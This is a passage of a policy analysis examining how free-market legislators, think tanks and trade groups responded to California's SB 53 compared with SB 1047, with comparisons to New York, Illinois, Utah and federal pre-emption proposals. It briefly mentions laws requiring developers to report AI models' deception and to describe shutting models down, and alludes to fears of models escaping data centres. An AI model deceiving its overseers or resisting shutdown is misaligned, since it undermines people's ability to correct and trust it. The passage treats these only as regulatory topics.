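Comparing only members who were in the Assembly for both votes removes the effect of elections. Mathis and Waldron had left by 2025. Twelve other Republicans served in both years, and none voted for SB 1047. Of the twelve, Dixon and Sanchez voted for SB 53, Hoover and Wallis voted against it, and the other eight did not vote.

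Democrats moved much further toward support. Sixteen of them had voted against SB 1047 or not voted. Nine were still in the Assembly a year later, and seven of those nine voted for SB 53: Tasha Boerner, Jacqui Irwin, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Sharon Quirk-Silva and Avelino Valencia. The other two did not vote.

| Members of both Assemblies who did not vote for SB 1047 | Voted for SB 53 | Voted against | Did not vote |
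|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (9) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Republicans (12) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

So the change from conduct rules to disclosure mainly won over hesitant Democrats, though it may not have been the only reason for their support. SB 53 grew out of a working group that a Democratic governor had appointed, and Wiener had negotiated the last amendments with the governor's staff. Any Democrat who had worried in 2024 about voting for a bill that Newsom might veto had much less reason to worry in 2025.

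### What the abstentions mean

Nine of the Assembly's 20 Republicans did not vote on SB 53. All nine had voted on the gambling bill taken up immediately before it, so they were probably present and chose not to take a position.

Abstaining counted against SB 53 as much as voting no would have. But abstaining is politically milder, and Republicans in the California State Assembly were willing to vote no that night. The Assembly's journal records their votes on three other technology bills within a few hours of SB 53.

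| Bill | Republican ayes | Republican noes | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier AI | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| SB 57, report on data centres and electricity | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| SB 274, licence-plate readers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| SB 295, collusion through algorithms | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The vote on SB 53 is the strongest support in California's roll calls for the idea that free-market critics can tolerate disclosure. Republicans opposed the other three bills almost as a bloc, but barely a third of them voted against SB 53. Of the four who voted for it, three voted against the bill on algorithmic collusion and the fourth, Gonzalez, didn't vote on that bill, so their support for SB 53 did not simply reflect a general willingness to regulate technology companies.

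There are two reasons to be cautious. First, SB 57 was also a bill about information, requiring a report on data centres, and 18 Republicans still opposed it. Limiting a bill to information evidently isn't enough to win Republicans' tolerance. Second, the large AI developers that SB 53 regulates had mostly stopped fighting it. Legislators who take their cue from business may have stayed quiet for that reason, whatever they thought about disclosure as a principle.

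### What Republicans said about it

The clearest Republican comments on the final text came at the committee hearing on 11 September, the day before the Assembly vote. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) provides a transcript. Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked most of the questions. She began with the standard free-market worry, asking "how do we know that we will not stifle innovation?"

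Wiener replied that SB 53 was "very light touch" and only required companies to be open about precautions they had already promised to take. He also argued that a law could protect innovation, because the public reaction might be far harsher if nobody acted and something went badly wrong. Someone who fears heavy regulation could accept that argument without valuing disclosure for its own sake.

Dixon then asked what the worst case was, and whether people with bad intentions would obey the law anyway. She said such people might work for companies with revenue below $500 million and so be "under the radar". Her objection supports a wider law, and it resembles Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. Wiener answered that he didn't want to burden start-ups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

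Finally, she asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. A lobbyist for Anthropic had supported the bill a few minutes earlier. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. Their representatives thanked Wiener for his changes but wanted more of them.

Joe Patterson, another Republican, asked how California could apply the law to companies outside the state. Wiener said it covered anyone doing business in California. He said he would prefer a single federal rule but did not expect one soon. The committee approved the bill 12–1. On the floor the next day, Dixon voted for it and Patterson did not vote.

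Neither Republican raised fraud or what consumers need to know. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, came closest to the anti-fraud argument when he said SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies "accountable to those promises". Dixon didn't say what had persuaded her, so we can't conclude from her vote that this argument works. But she was not an easy vote to win. Shortly before the Assembly took up SB 53, she had cast the only vote against a greenhouse gas bill that 71 members, including many Republicans, supported.

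### Party and free-market belief

Party is a poor measure of what a legislator believes about markets. Some Republicans distrust large technology companies more than regulators, and some Democrats, particularly in California, are protective of the technology industry. Some of the sixteen Assembly Democrats who withheld their votes from SB 1047 may have had conventional free-market objections to it, and a count of Republicans would miss them. If the seven who later voted for SB 53 included some of these objectors, that count would also understate how much disclosure appealed to market-minded legislators.

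Both final votes took place in the closing days of a session, when members vote on dozens of bills. On 12 September the Assembly met at 1 p.m. and was still voting after 1 a.m. At such times members often follow their party's recommendation, return a favour to a colleague, or save their opposition for bills that might fail. SB 53 had 18 more votes than it needed, so a Republican who voted aye did not affect the outcome and risked nothing except perhaps some goodwill within the party.

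### New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's did, and with more Republican support. The RAISE Act, sponsored by Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, would have required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also contained a conduct rule, much like SB 1047's, that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

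In June 2025 the bill passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and at least 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it.

| Vote | Conduct rule on release? | Republican ayes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | Yes | 12% |
| SB 53, California Assembly | No | 20% |
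| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | Yes | At least 34% |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | Yes | At least 77% |

The RAISE Act did considerably better among Republicans than SB 53, though it should have done worse if a bill's content decided how they voted. This may be because New York's Republicans differ from California's, or because the bill attracted less national attention than SB 1047 before it passed. Republican support differed much more between the two states than between California's two bills.

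Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten version dropped the ban on release, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and created an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Votes on the rewritten text are weak evidence of legislators' views on disclosure. Those who voted for it were carrying out a bargain with the governor, and a member who disliked all AI regulation could have supported the changes because they made an existing law milder.

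### Illinois and Utah

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, a provision that California's legislature removed from SB 53 before passing it. A legislator who votes for SB 315 accepts outside checks on developers as well as disclosure, and so accepts more regulation than one who voted for SB 53. A vote against SB 315 is harder to interpret, because a free-market critic could oppose mandatory audits and still accept a law that only required companies to publish their plans.

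Utah is a more direct test because Republicans control its legislature and one of them wrote its AI transparency bill. Doug Fiefia, a state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children, and would have protected whistleblowers. The child-safety plans may have attracted conservatives who cared little about catastrophic risk, so the bill is an imperfect stand-in for SB 53.

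A Utah House committee approved HB 286. Then, in February 2026, the White House told the state's legislators that it opposed the bill and thought it could not be fixed. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

The White House objected that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda, which favours a single national policy over state laws. California couldn't meet this objection by redrafting, and a Republican sponsor in a Republican state couldn't meet it either. Legislators who might have voted for disclosure on its merits had a strong reason to let the bill die quietly, and roll-call records can't show how many such legislators there were.

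## What free-market organisations and writers said

Several free-market critics wrote about both SB 1047 and SB 53. Two of them, the policy writer Dean Ball and the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, gave SB 53 a qualified endorsement. The others at most preferred it to SB 1047, and would rather have had a federal law or no law.

### Dean Ball on the two bills

Ball was one of SB 1047's best-known opponents. He set out his case in an April 2024 email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. At the time, the bill required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. Ball thought nobody could promise that about a general-purpose tool, and he called the idea of models escaping from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He also helped draft a federal bill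 to override state laws of this kind. One of his co-authors described the federal bill in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

Even so, he liked one part of SB 1047. After the veto, when he was a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, he said on a Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". He added that the plans would have helped clarify what the bill meant by reasonable care.

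Ball then worked for the Trump administration and co-wrote its AI Action Plan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). His government job prevented him from commenting on state bills. He left in mid-August 2025 and soon published his fullest assessment of SB 53, *What's up with the States?*, in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

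Ball liked much about the bill. Its thresholds depended on company size, which spared start-ups. Developers could choose how to manage risk, and no official had to approve their plans. He called this "pseudoregulatory", because the state would only hold developers to rules they had written themselves. He also hoped the bill would give other governments a light American standard to copy instead of the European Union's much more demanding code of practice for AI developers.

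Ball also had several complaints, but the September amendments dealt with three. He feared that annual audits would reduce safety plans to box-ticking, and the legislature removed the audits. He wanted developers to report a model's deception only if it posed a material risk, and the enacted text has a similar condition. He also thought the bill was too detailed about what developers must say about responding to incidents, such as whether they could promptly shut a model down. The enacted law only requires them to say how they identify and respond to incidents. His larger worry, which no amendment could remove, was that SB 53 gave future legislatures "an easy hook" for turning disclosure into real regulation.

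In September Ball told Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". After Newsom signed SB 53, Ball gave it a lukewarm endorsement in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, describing it as not very harmful and in many ways good.

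SB 53 was milder than the bill vetoed in 2024, but Ball had also changed his mind about the danger. In August 2025 he wrote that he found the catastrophic risks "believable enough". This change probably made him more willing to support a law, though it can't explain everything, because his comments after the 2024 veto show that he already favoured publishing safety plans. His August post also praised New York's RAISE Act alongside SB 53, without mentioning that the version at the time would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. His support for SB 53 is therefore not clear evidence that he prefers disclosure rules to conduct rules.

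Ball later proposed a federal transparency law that would also stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. His earlier approval of SB 53 did not depend on limiting state laws. He also gave it well before July 2026, when he joined OpenAI to lead a team that works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported the move.

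### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

The four measures that Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published in October 2024 are the best evidence of how much disclosure a free-market critic might accept. The two men disagreed about SB 1047 and said so. Their argument, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) reproduces it, runs as follows:

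1. The most advanced AI research takes place inside a few companies, which now rarely publish it.
2. Those companies say that AI policy should be made democratically.
3. People can't deliberate about technology if they don't know what companies are building.
4. An uninformed public might pass "clueless laws", or might do nothing when it needed to act.
5. Companies should therefore tell the public what their systems can do and what they are training them to do.

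They also feared that a company could build an AI system powerful enough to change the world while only its own staff, and perhaps senior government officials, knew about it. They considered such secrecy incompatible with a republican form of government. Libertarians who distrust the state have an obvious reason to share that fear.

SB 53 contains less than they asked for.

| Ball and Kokotajlo, October 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
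|---|---|
| Tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan | No such duty; large developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Publish the goals and principles that developers train models to follow | Only the model's "intended uses" |
| Publish safety cases, which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
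| Protect whistleblowers roughly as SB 1047 would have | Narrower protection, mainly for employees with safety responsibilities |

The first measure would not have required a company to reveal how it had achieved the capability. The company could also have remained anonymous by making the announcement through the federal government's AI Safety Institute. The July version of SB 53 came closer to this measure because it would have required developers to tell the state when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

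Ball and Kokotajlo said companies could adopt all four measures voluntarily, so their article doesn't commit either of them to a statute. But Ball, who opposed SB 1047, co-signed a list that went further than the law California passed a year later, so for him, at least, the amount of disclosure was not the obstacle.

### Reason, the Abundance Institute and R Street

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from autumn 2025, described SB 1047 as heavy-handed and SB 53 as "already a better first step". It suggested that SB 53, despite its flaws, might serve as a model for other states until Congress acts, which implies approval of the bill and not just a preference for it over SB 1047. But that approval was conditional on the state keeping the definition of a frontier model up to date and making real use of the reports it receives.

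Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who objected in most detail to the whistleblower provisions, was less impressed. In *More on SB 53* he observed that SB 53 had dropped SB 1047's "vague and impossible to comply with" rules on how companies develop models, and agreed that this made it less onerous. But he thought the risks were small and that SB 53 would do little to reduce them, so "its costs outweigh its benefits for companies of all sizes". He proposed several repairs to the bill to limit the damage from a law he didn't want.

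Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute wrote a hostile column in October 2025, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. Its two opening paragraphs complain that SB 53 could expose trade secrets and that it penalises paperwork errors rather than harm. Greenhut then revealed that ChatGPT had largely written those paragraphs. He said he couldn't take issue with the summary, but this is weak evidence that he or R Street had examined SB 53 and reached those conclusions. His own, more general position was that government should regulate AI "as little as possible", and he preferred a federal approach to a state one. He conceded that the industry could manage most of California's new AI laws, but warned that regulation tends to suffocate ideas a little at a time.

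Greenhut quoted his colleague Adam Thierer, who had told Congress a month earlier that states were importing European-style regulation. Unlike Greenhut, Thierer was open to federal transparency rules as part of a law overriding the states.

### Cato and the American Enterprise Institute

In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a set of non-binding promises. Juan Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. A week later, also for Cato, Londono (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and put free expression at risk.

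Someone with these views could support a law against breaking published promises, but could just as easily oppose one that makes companies publish them. The views therefore don't show where Cato falls on the scale of acceptance.

Some members of the Trump administration wanted a stricter rule than SB 53, under which AI models would undergo government-monitored testing before release, much as new drugs do. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, opposed the idea in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, rejecting the comparison because AI models are not drugs. Like Ball's case against SB 1047, this is an argument against requiring proof of safety in advance, and it does not settle whether developers should have to disclose information. In October 2026, AEI published *Regulating the Frontier*, a long comparison of the California, New York and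 Illinois disclosure laws.

### Investors and trade groups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, it predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the firm argued that most start-ups would have to leave California, while big companies with large legal teams would shape the bill's vague definitions to suit themselves.

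Andreessen Horowitz used much the same argument against SB 53. Collin McCune, who leads the firm's government affairs work, said the new law "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (quoted in Project Liberty, 2025). This argument had some force against SB 1047 but has much less against SB 53, because few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and those that do have only the lighter duties unless their revenue exceeds $500 million. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* mentions that the firm also objects to state AI laws on constitutional grounds, and that objection doesn't depend on how light the law is.

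Vanessa Day, who runs the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group for small technology companies, was more conciliatory. In *Viewpoint*, Day (2025) conceded that SB 53 "creates some AI transparency in California". She objected to state-by-state regulation and wanted Congress to replace it with a national policy that could include high standards of transparency. Her position comes close to accepting disclosure only in exchange for pre-emption.

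On 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a list of the bill's opponents, almost all of them business groups. Five opposed the bill outright: the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, a software trade association and a Los Angeles business federation. Four more would have dropped their opposition if the legislature had made the changes they wanted: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest amendments.

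None of the think tanks that signed the 2024 coalition letter against SB 1047 is on this list or among the more than fifty registered supporters of SB 53. They may have cared less about SB 53, but it is equally possible that they chose to write columns instead of letters to a committee.

CalChamber had called SB 1047 "broken at its core" because the bill regulated the development of the technology, but later said in *Artificial Intelligence* that it could back "reasonable safety frameworks" as long as they left the models unregulated. SB 53 fits that description fairly well, yet CalChamber still opposed it. Most of the changes it still wanted, in a joint letter with TechNet and CCIA, concerned details such as penalties and deadlines, so it probably wasn't opposing the bill over the principle of disclosure. But "oppose unless amended" is also a bargaining position, and a group that hopes for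 further concessions has no reason to say it is satisfied.

### The positions side by side

Voting, one of the four degrees of acceptance, doesn't apply to writers and organisations. In the table, "endorses" means the author approved of SB 53 as a law, and "prefers" means only that the author thought it better than SB 1047.

| Author | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 | Degree of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
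| Dean Ball | Opposed, April 2024 | Worth doing, September 2025; good in many ways, October 2025 | Endorses, with reservations |
| Reason Foundation | "Heavy-handed" | Better first step and possible model, autumn 2025 | Endorses, with conditions |
| Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute | Impossible to comply with | Less onerous, but not worth its costs, September 2025 | Prefers |
| Adam Thierer, R Street | R Street signed the coalition letter against it, June 2024 | Asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, September 2025 | Open to disclosure with pre-emption |
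| Vanessa Day, American Innovators Network | – | Some transparency gained, but wants a national policy, October 2025 | Open to disclosure with pre-emption |
| Steven Greenhut, R Street | R Street signed the coalition letter | Wants as little regulation as possible, October 2025 | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, August 2024 | Opposed, autumn 2025 | None |
| CalChamber, with TechNet and CCIA | CalChamber: "broken at its core" | Opposed unless amended, September 2025 | None, but appreciated the amendments |
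| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed, September 2025 | None |

Both endorsements come from people who write about policy. The investors and trade groups, whose money or members' money is at stake, endorsed nothing.

### Why some of them approved

The supporters' main argument is that states should gather information before they write rules. Reason pointed out that nobody has yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour by AI models. If a state writes technical requirements now, they will probably be bad. Incident reports and risk assessments would let it learn first. The California working group had given the same answer to the complaint about hypothetical harms.

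Reason and Ball also valued SB 53 for letting companies try different ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers are still working out how to do this testing. The early version of SB 1047, by contrast, required a developer to certify its model's safety before it began testing, as the Chamber of Progress complained.

Third, Reason argued that SB 53 follows existing national and international standards instead of inventing Californian ones. This is partly right. The law requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates such standards into its framework, but it doesn't require the developer to adopt any of them, so it avoids conflict between standards mainly by not setting one. Ball's hope of heading off European rules was a more pragmatic version of the same argument, since a critic who expects regulation anyway might accept a light rule to prevent a stricter one.

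### What the critics still disliked

Reason, which liked SB 53, made the strongest objection to its paperwork. It noted that large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, even if nothing has changed, and warned that routine filings would bury the important ones. SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, which should help. The larger danger is that nobody at the Office of Emergency Services will have the time or knowledge to use the filings.

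The objection about trade secrets is weaker than it sounds, because a developer may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. CalChamber and its allies thought developers should not have to justify their redactions, but without that duty, outsiders could not tell whether a redaction protected a secret or hid an embarrassing result. Their worry about the confidential summaries is more serious, because a file describing the dangers of several companies' unreleased models would be a tempting target for foreign spies.

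A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Chilson and the trade groups also wanted the law to state that other people's changes don't trigger this duty. A court would probably agree, because the duty applies when a developer deploys a model. But one extra sentence in the law would have removed the doubt for developers of open models, who can't control or even identify the people who modify their models.

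Almost everyone criticised the thresholds, but for incompatible reasons. The trade groups wanted the law to cover small companies with dangerous models. Chilson thought the exemption for smaller companies made no sense if the danger comes from the model, although he saw the practical case for it. He also said that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately face the heavier duties, which might discourage it from competing with the AI companies. He acknowledged that the practical effect is small because such firms will almost certainly license another company's model. But Ball thought company size was the right test.

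Reason was concerned that a fixed amount of computing power will soon correspond to a different level of capability. It noted that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. If this continues for four years, a developer will be able to match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 won't apply to the new model. Free-market critics can accept this flaw, because the law's reach would shrink over time unless the legislature updated it.

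The objection that states would create a patchwork of rules looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. That year, Reason contrasted California's SB 53 with New York's bill, which also used training costs as a test, and with a Michigan bill that ignored computing power and covered companies spending more than $100 million a year. New York has since rewritten its law to resemble California's. In October 2026, AEI described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws still differ, for example in New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and Illinois's audits, but developers don't face three unrelated systems.

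The audits in Illinois lend more support to the fear, expressed by Ball, Chilson and Greenhut, that disclosure is a first step toward further regulation. Ball wrote that the sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act surely had many more laws in mind, and that their enthusiasm worried him. Greenhut asked how an industry can thrive under a constant threat of new legislation. Chilson advised companies below the revenue threshold to plan for losing their exemption. This objection is the hardest to answer by redrafting because it concerns laws that nobody has written yet, so a critic could accept every clause of SB 53 and still oppose it.

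### The arguments that won them over

The critics who accepted SB 53 mostly did so for reasons other than the anti-fraud and consumer-information arguments.

Reason argued mainly that disclosure would give the state "the data it needs to address risks as they emerge". Ball and Kokotajlo made a similar argument from democratic deliberation, but focused on informing voters rather than officials. In August 2025 Ball defended SB 53 as a modest way for government to manage rare disasters. None of them presented disclosure rules mainly as a law against deceiving people. Ball and Kokotajlo came closest, writing that whistleblowers would help hold companies to their own commitments.

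It was Senator Scott Wiener and his allies who emphasised broken promises. A press release from his office described SB 53 as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments to create "a level playing field" and greater accountability. Free-market writers may well like that argument, but there is little sign that it persuaded those who came to accept disclosure rules.

Ball did use the consumer-information argument, but for something SB 53 doesn't require. He and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish the principles their models follow, partly so that users could tell whether a model's odd behaviour was intended. In the autumn of 2025 he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that parents want to know what a chatbot will do if a child talks about self-harm, and whether its developer has given it a political slant. But he was sceptical of any appeal to the public for disclosures about catastrophic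 risk, as his remark to Transformer shows.

The argument from evidence is awkward for its free-market supporters because the state may regulate more whether disclosure works or fails. Reason hoped that the reports would help policymakers refine their laws and write "more responsive regulations", but it also warned that legislators might turn to stricter measures if the reports became empty formalities. Chilson and Greenhut could cite either possibility as a reason to oppose the first law. Reason would presumably answer that informed regulation is better than uninformed regulation, but this would persuade only someone who expects regulation to come anyway.

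### What the AI companies said

A company's support for SB 53 shows what it thinks is good for itself, and perhaps for the public, but not what free-market advocates think. Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

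That argument is sound economics. But Anthropic already published its safety policy and detailed system cards, so SB 53 would require little more of it and would bind competitors who published less. Anthropic may have had both motives.

OpenAI avoided taking a side on SB 53. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. As Transformer pointed out, the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. So besides avoiding duplication, OpenAI's plan could have exempted a company from the publication requirements that were SB 53's main purpose. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called the letter disingenuous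 because OpenAI had never set out principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred.

Meta had declined to sign the European code, unlike most frontier developers. In August 2025 it launched a political action committee in California to oppose AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another. Neither committee shows what its backers thought of SB 53 in particular. The official lists of the bill's supporters and opponents don't include Meta, Google or OpenAI. But Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, so they could benefit from that opposition without publicly opposing the bill themselves. According to Transformer, the industry made most of its complaints about SB 53 in Wiener's office rather than in public.

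### Who wrote and who stayed quiet

Published statements overrepresent people with strong views. A free-market critic who found SB 53 acceptable but uninteresting had little reason to write about it, while trade groups are paid to object. This probably makes the free-market camp look more hostile than it was.

In October 2025, Ball complained that libertarians had fought SB 53 while mostly ignoring AB 325, a California law on pricing algorithms that carries up to three years in prison. He considered AB 325 far more dangerous to the economy, and thought libertarians had overlooked it because they were busy fighting the AI safety community, which had sponsored SB 53. If he was right, some of the opposition to SB 53 was a reaction to its supporters, and even a perfectly drafted disclosure law would have faced it.

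The favourable evidence has the opposite weakness, because much of it comes from one man. Ball wrote more about SB 53 than any other free-market critic, and his views are unusual. Less than three weeks after the veto of SB 1047, he published joint proposals with a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed with him about that bill, and by 2025 he had come to take catastrophic risk seriously. The only other endorsement is a commentary from Reason. These two cases show that a free-market critic can accept a disclosure law without giving up other free-market beliefs, but not how many do.

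## Disclosure in exchange for federal pre-emption

Adam Thierer and Vanessa Day were open to disclosure rules if Congress wrote them and the states could no longer write their own. Since 2025 members of Congress and the White House have proposed several versions of this bargain. Some would have required no disclosure, and others would have required published safety plans and outside audits. Critics' reactions to these proposals suggest how much disclosure free-market advocates would accept in exchange for a single national rule.

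### The case against fifty rules

Thierer's testimony to Congress in September 2025 added to the familiar complaint that companies end up following the strictest state's rules. He argued that a state that wants lighter rules can't really try them out, and that differences between states hold back products that improve as more people use them. He also thought state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models, so he wanted to leave the safety of those models to federal agencies.

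Someone who accepts this argument could welcome from Congress the same disclosure rule that they opposed in California.

The complaint that state rules differ is stronger against conduct rules than against disclosure rules. Two states could demand incompatible safeguards, but a developer can usually satisfy several disclosure laws at once by publishing everything that any of them requires. For example, a developer that reports incidents to both New York and California within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's deadline.

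Fifty disclosure laws would still cost more than one. Fifty agencies might hold confidential reports about unreleased models, and fifty attorneys general could each penalise the same false statement. If every state copied SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the fines for that statement could total $50 million. Audits support Thierer's case even more strongly, because Illinois can make a developer hire an auditor even if legislators in the other 49 states think the expense is pointless.

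His point about classified intelligence is a good reason for federal agencies to test models, but not for stopping states from requiring disclosure. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. The state disclosure rules in SB 53 haven't prevented this federal testing.

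### What each side offered

| Proposal | Who proposed it | What developers would disclose | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Republicans in Congress | Nothing | No enforcement of most AI-specific rules for ten years, later cut to five |
| Executive order, December 2025 | President Trump | Nothing yet; a regulator would consider a federal standard | Lawsuits against state AI laws and threats to withhold federal money |
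| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents | No state laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same six | The same, plus redacted audit reports | No new state duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports |
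| Senate talks, September 2026 | Two Republicans and a Democrat | Unsettled | Federal law would override state AI laws |

### Pre-emption with nothing in return

The 2025 moratorium was part of a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while letting them keep laws that made AI easier to build or use. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed it in the Senate and negotiated the five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

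The vote makes pre-emption look more unpopular than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. It is also weak evidence of views on disclosure, which wasn't on offer. The moratorium better shows what its supporters would have settled for. In the title of an article published on 30 June, Thierer said that the compromise "offers a path forward". In September he told Congress that it could try another moratorium or pre-empt particular kinds of state law, with federal transparency rules optional in either case. So Thierer would have accepted pre-emption without a federal disclosure rule, though he may still think disclosure worthwhile.

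Dean Ball proposed a federal transparency law in exchange for three years of pre-emption. The time limit makes the trade less risky for people who favour state regulation, because if the federal rule turned out to be weak, the states would get their powers back without needing Congress to act.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking some of what Congress had refused him. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, notes that Trump also asked the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with his AI policy.

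In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

So the administration did not oppose all mandatory disclosure. But asking a regulator to consider a standard does not require anyone to adopt one, and it is doubtful that an agency created to regulate communications has authority over AI models. A federal standard could also be very weak and still displace stronger state laws.

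In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light-touch national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. Senior officials became more worried about frontier AI in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. They briefly considered government review of models before release, but the order Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary review. By then the administration had opposed state disclosure laws for six months without establishing a compulsory federal one.

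At a conference in February 2026, Scott Wiener called it "outrageous" that the administration was doing nothing itself while telling the states to do nothing either (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He also said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, so he was objecting to pre-emption without a federal replacement.

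### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a replacement in a 269-page discussion draft, which they released with four colleagues. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work but argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

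Most of the draft's disclosure duties came from those states' laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The incident reporting rules covered thefts of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California's law does not, but they left out deception by a model.

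The draft was much stricter than SB 53 in other respects. Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year, and then every six months, to check whether they were following their frameworks and whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the delay as one violation.

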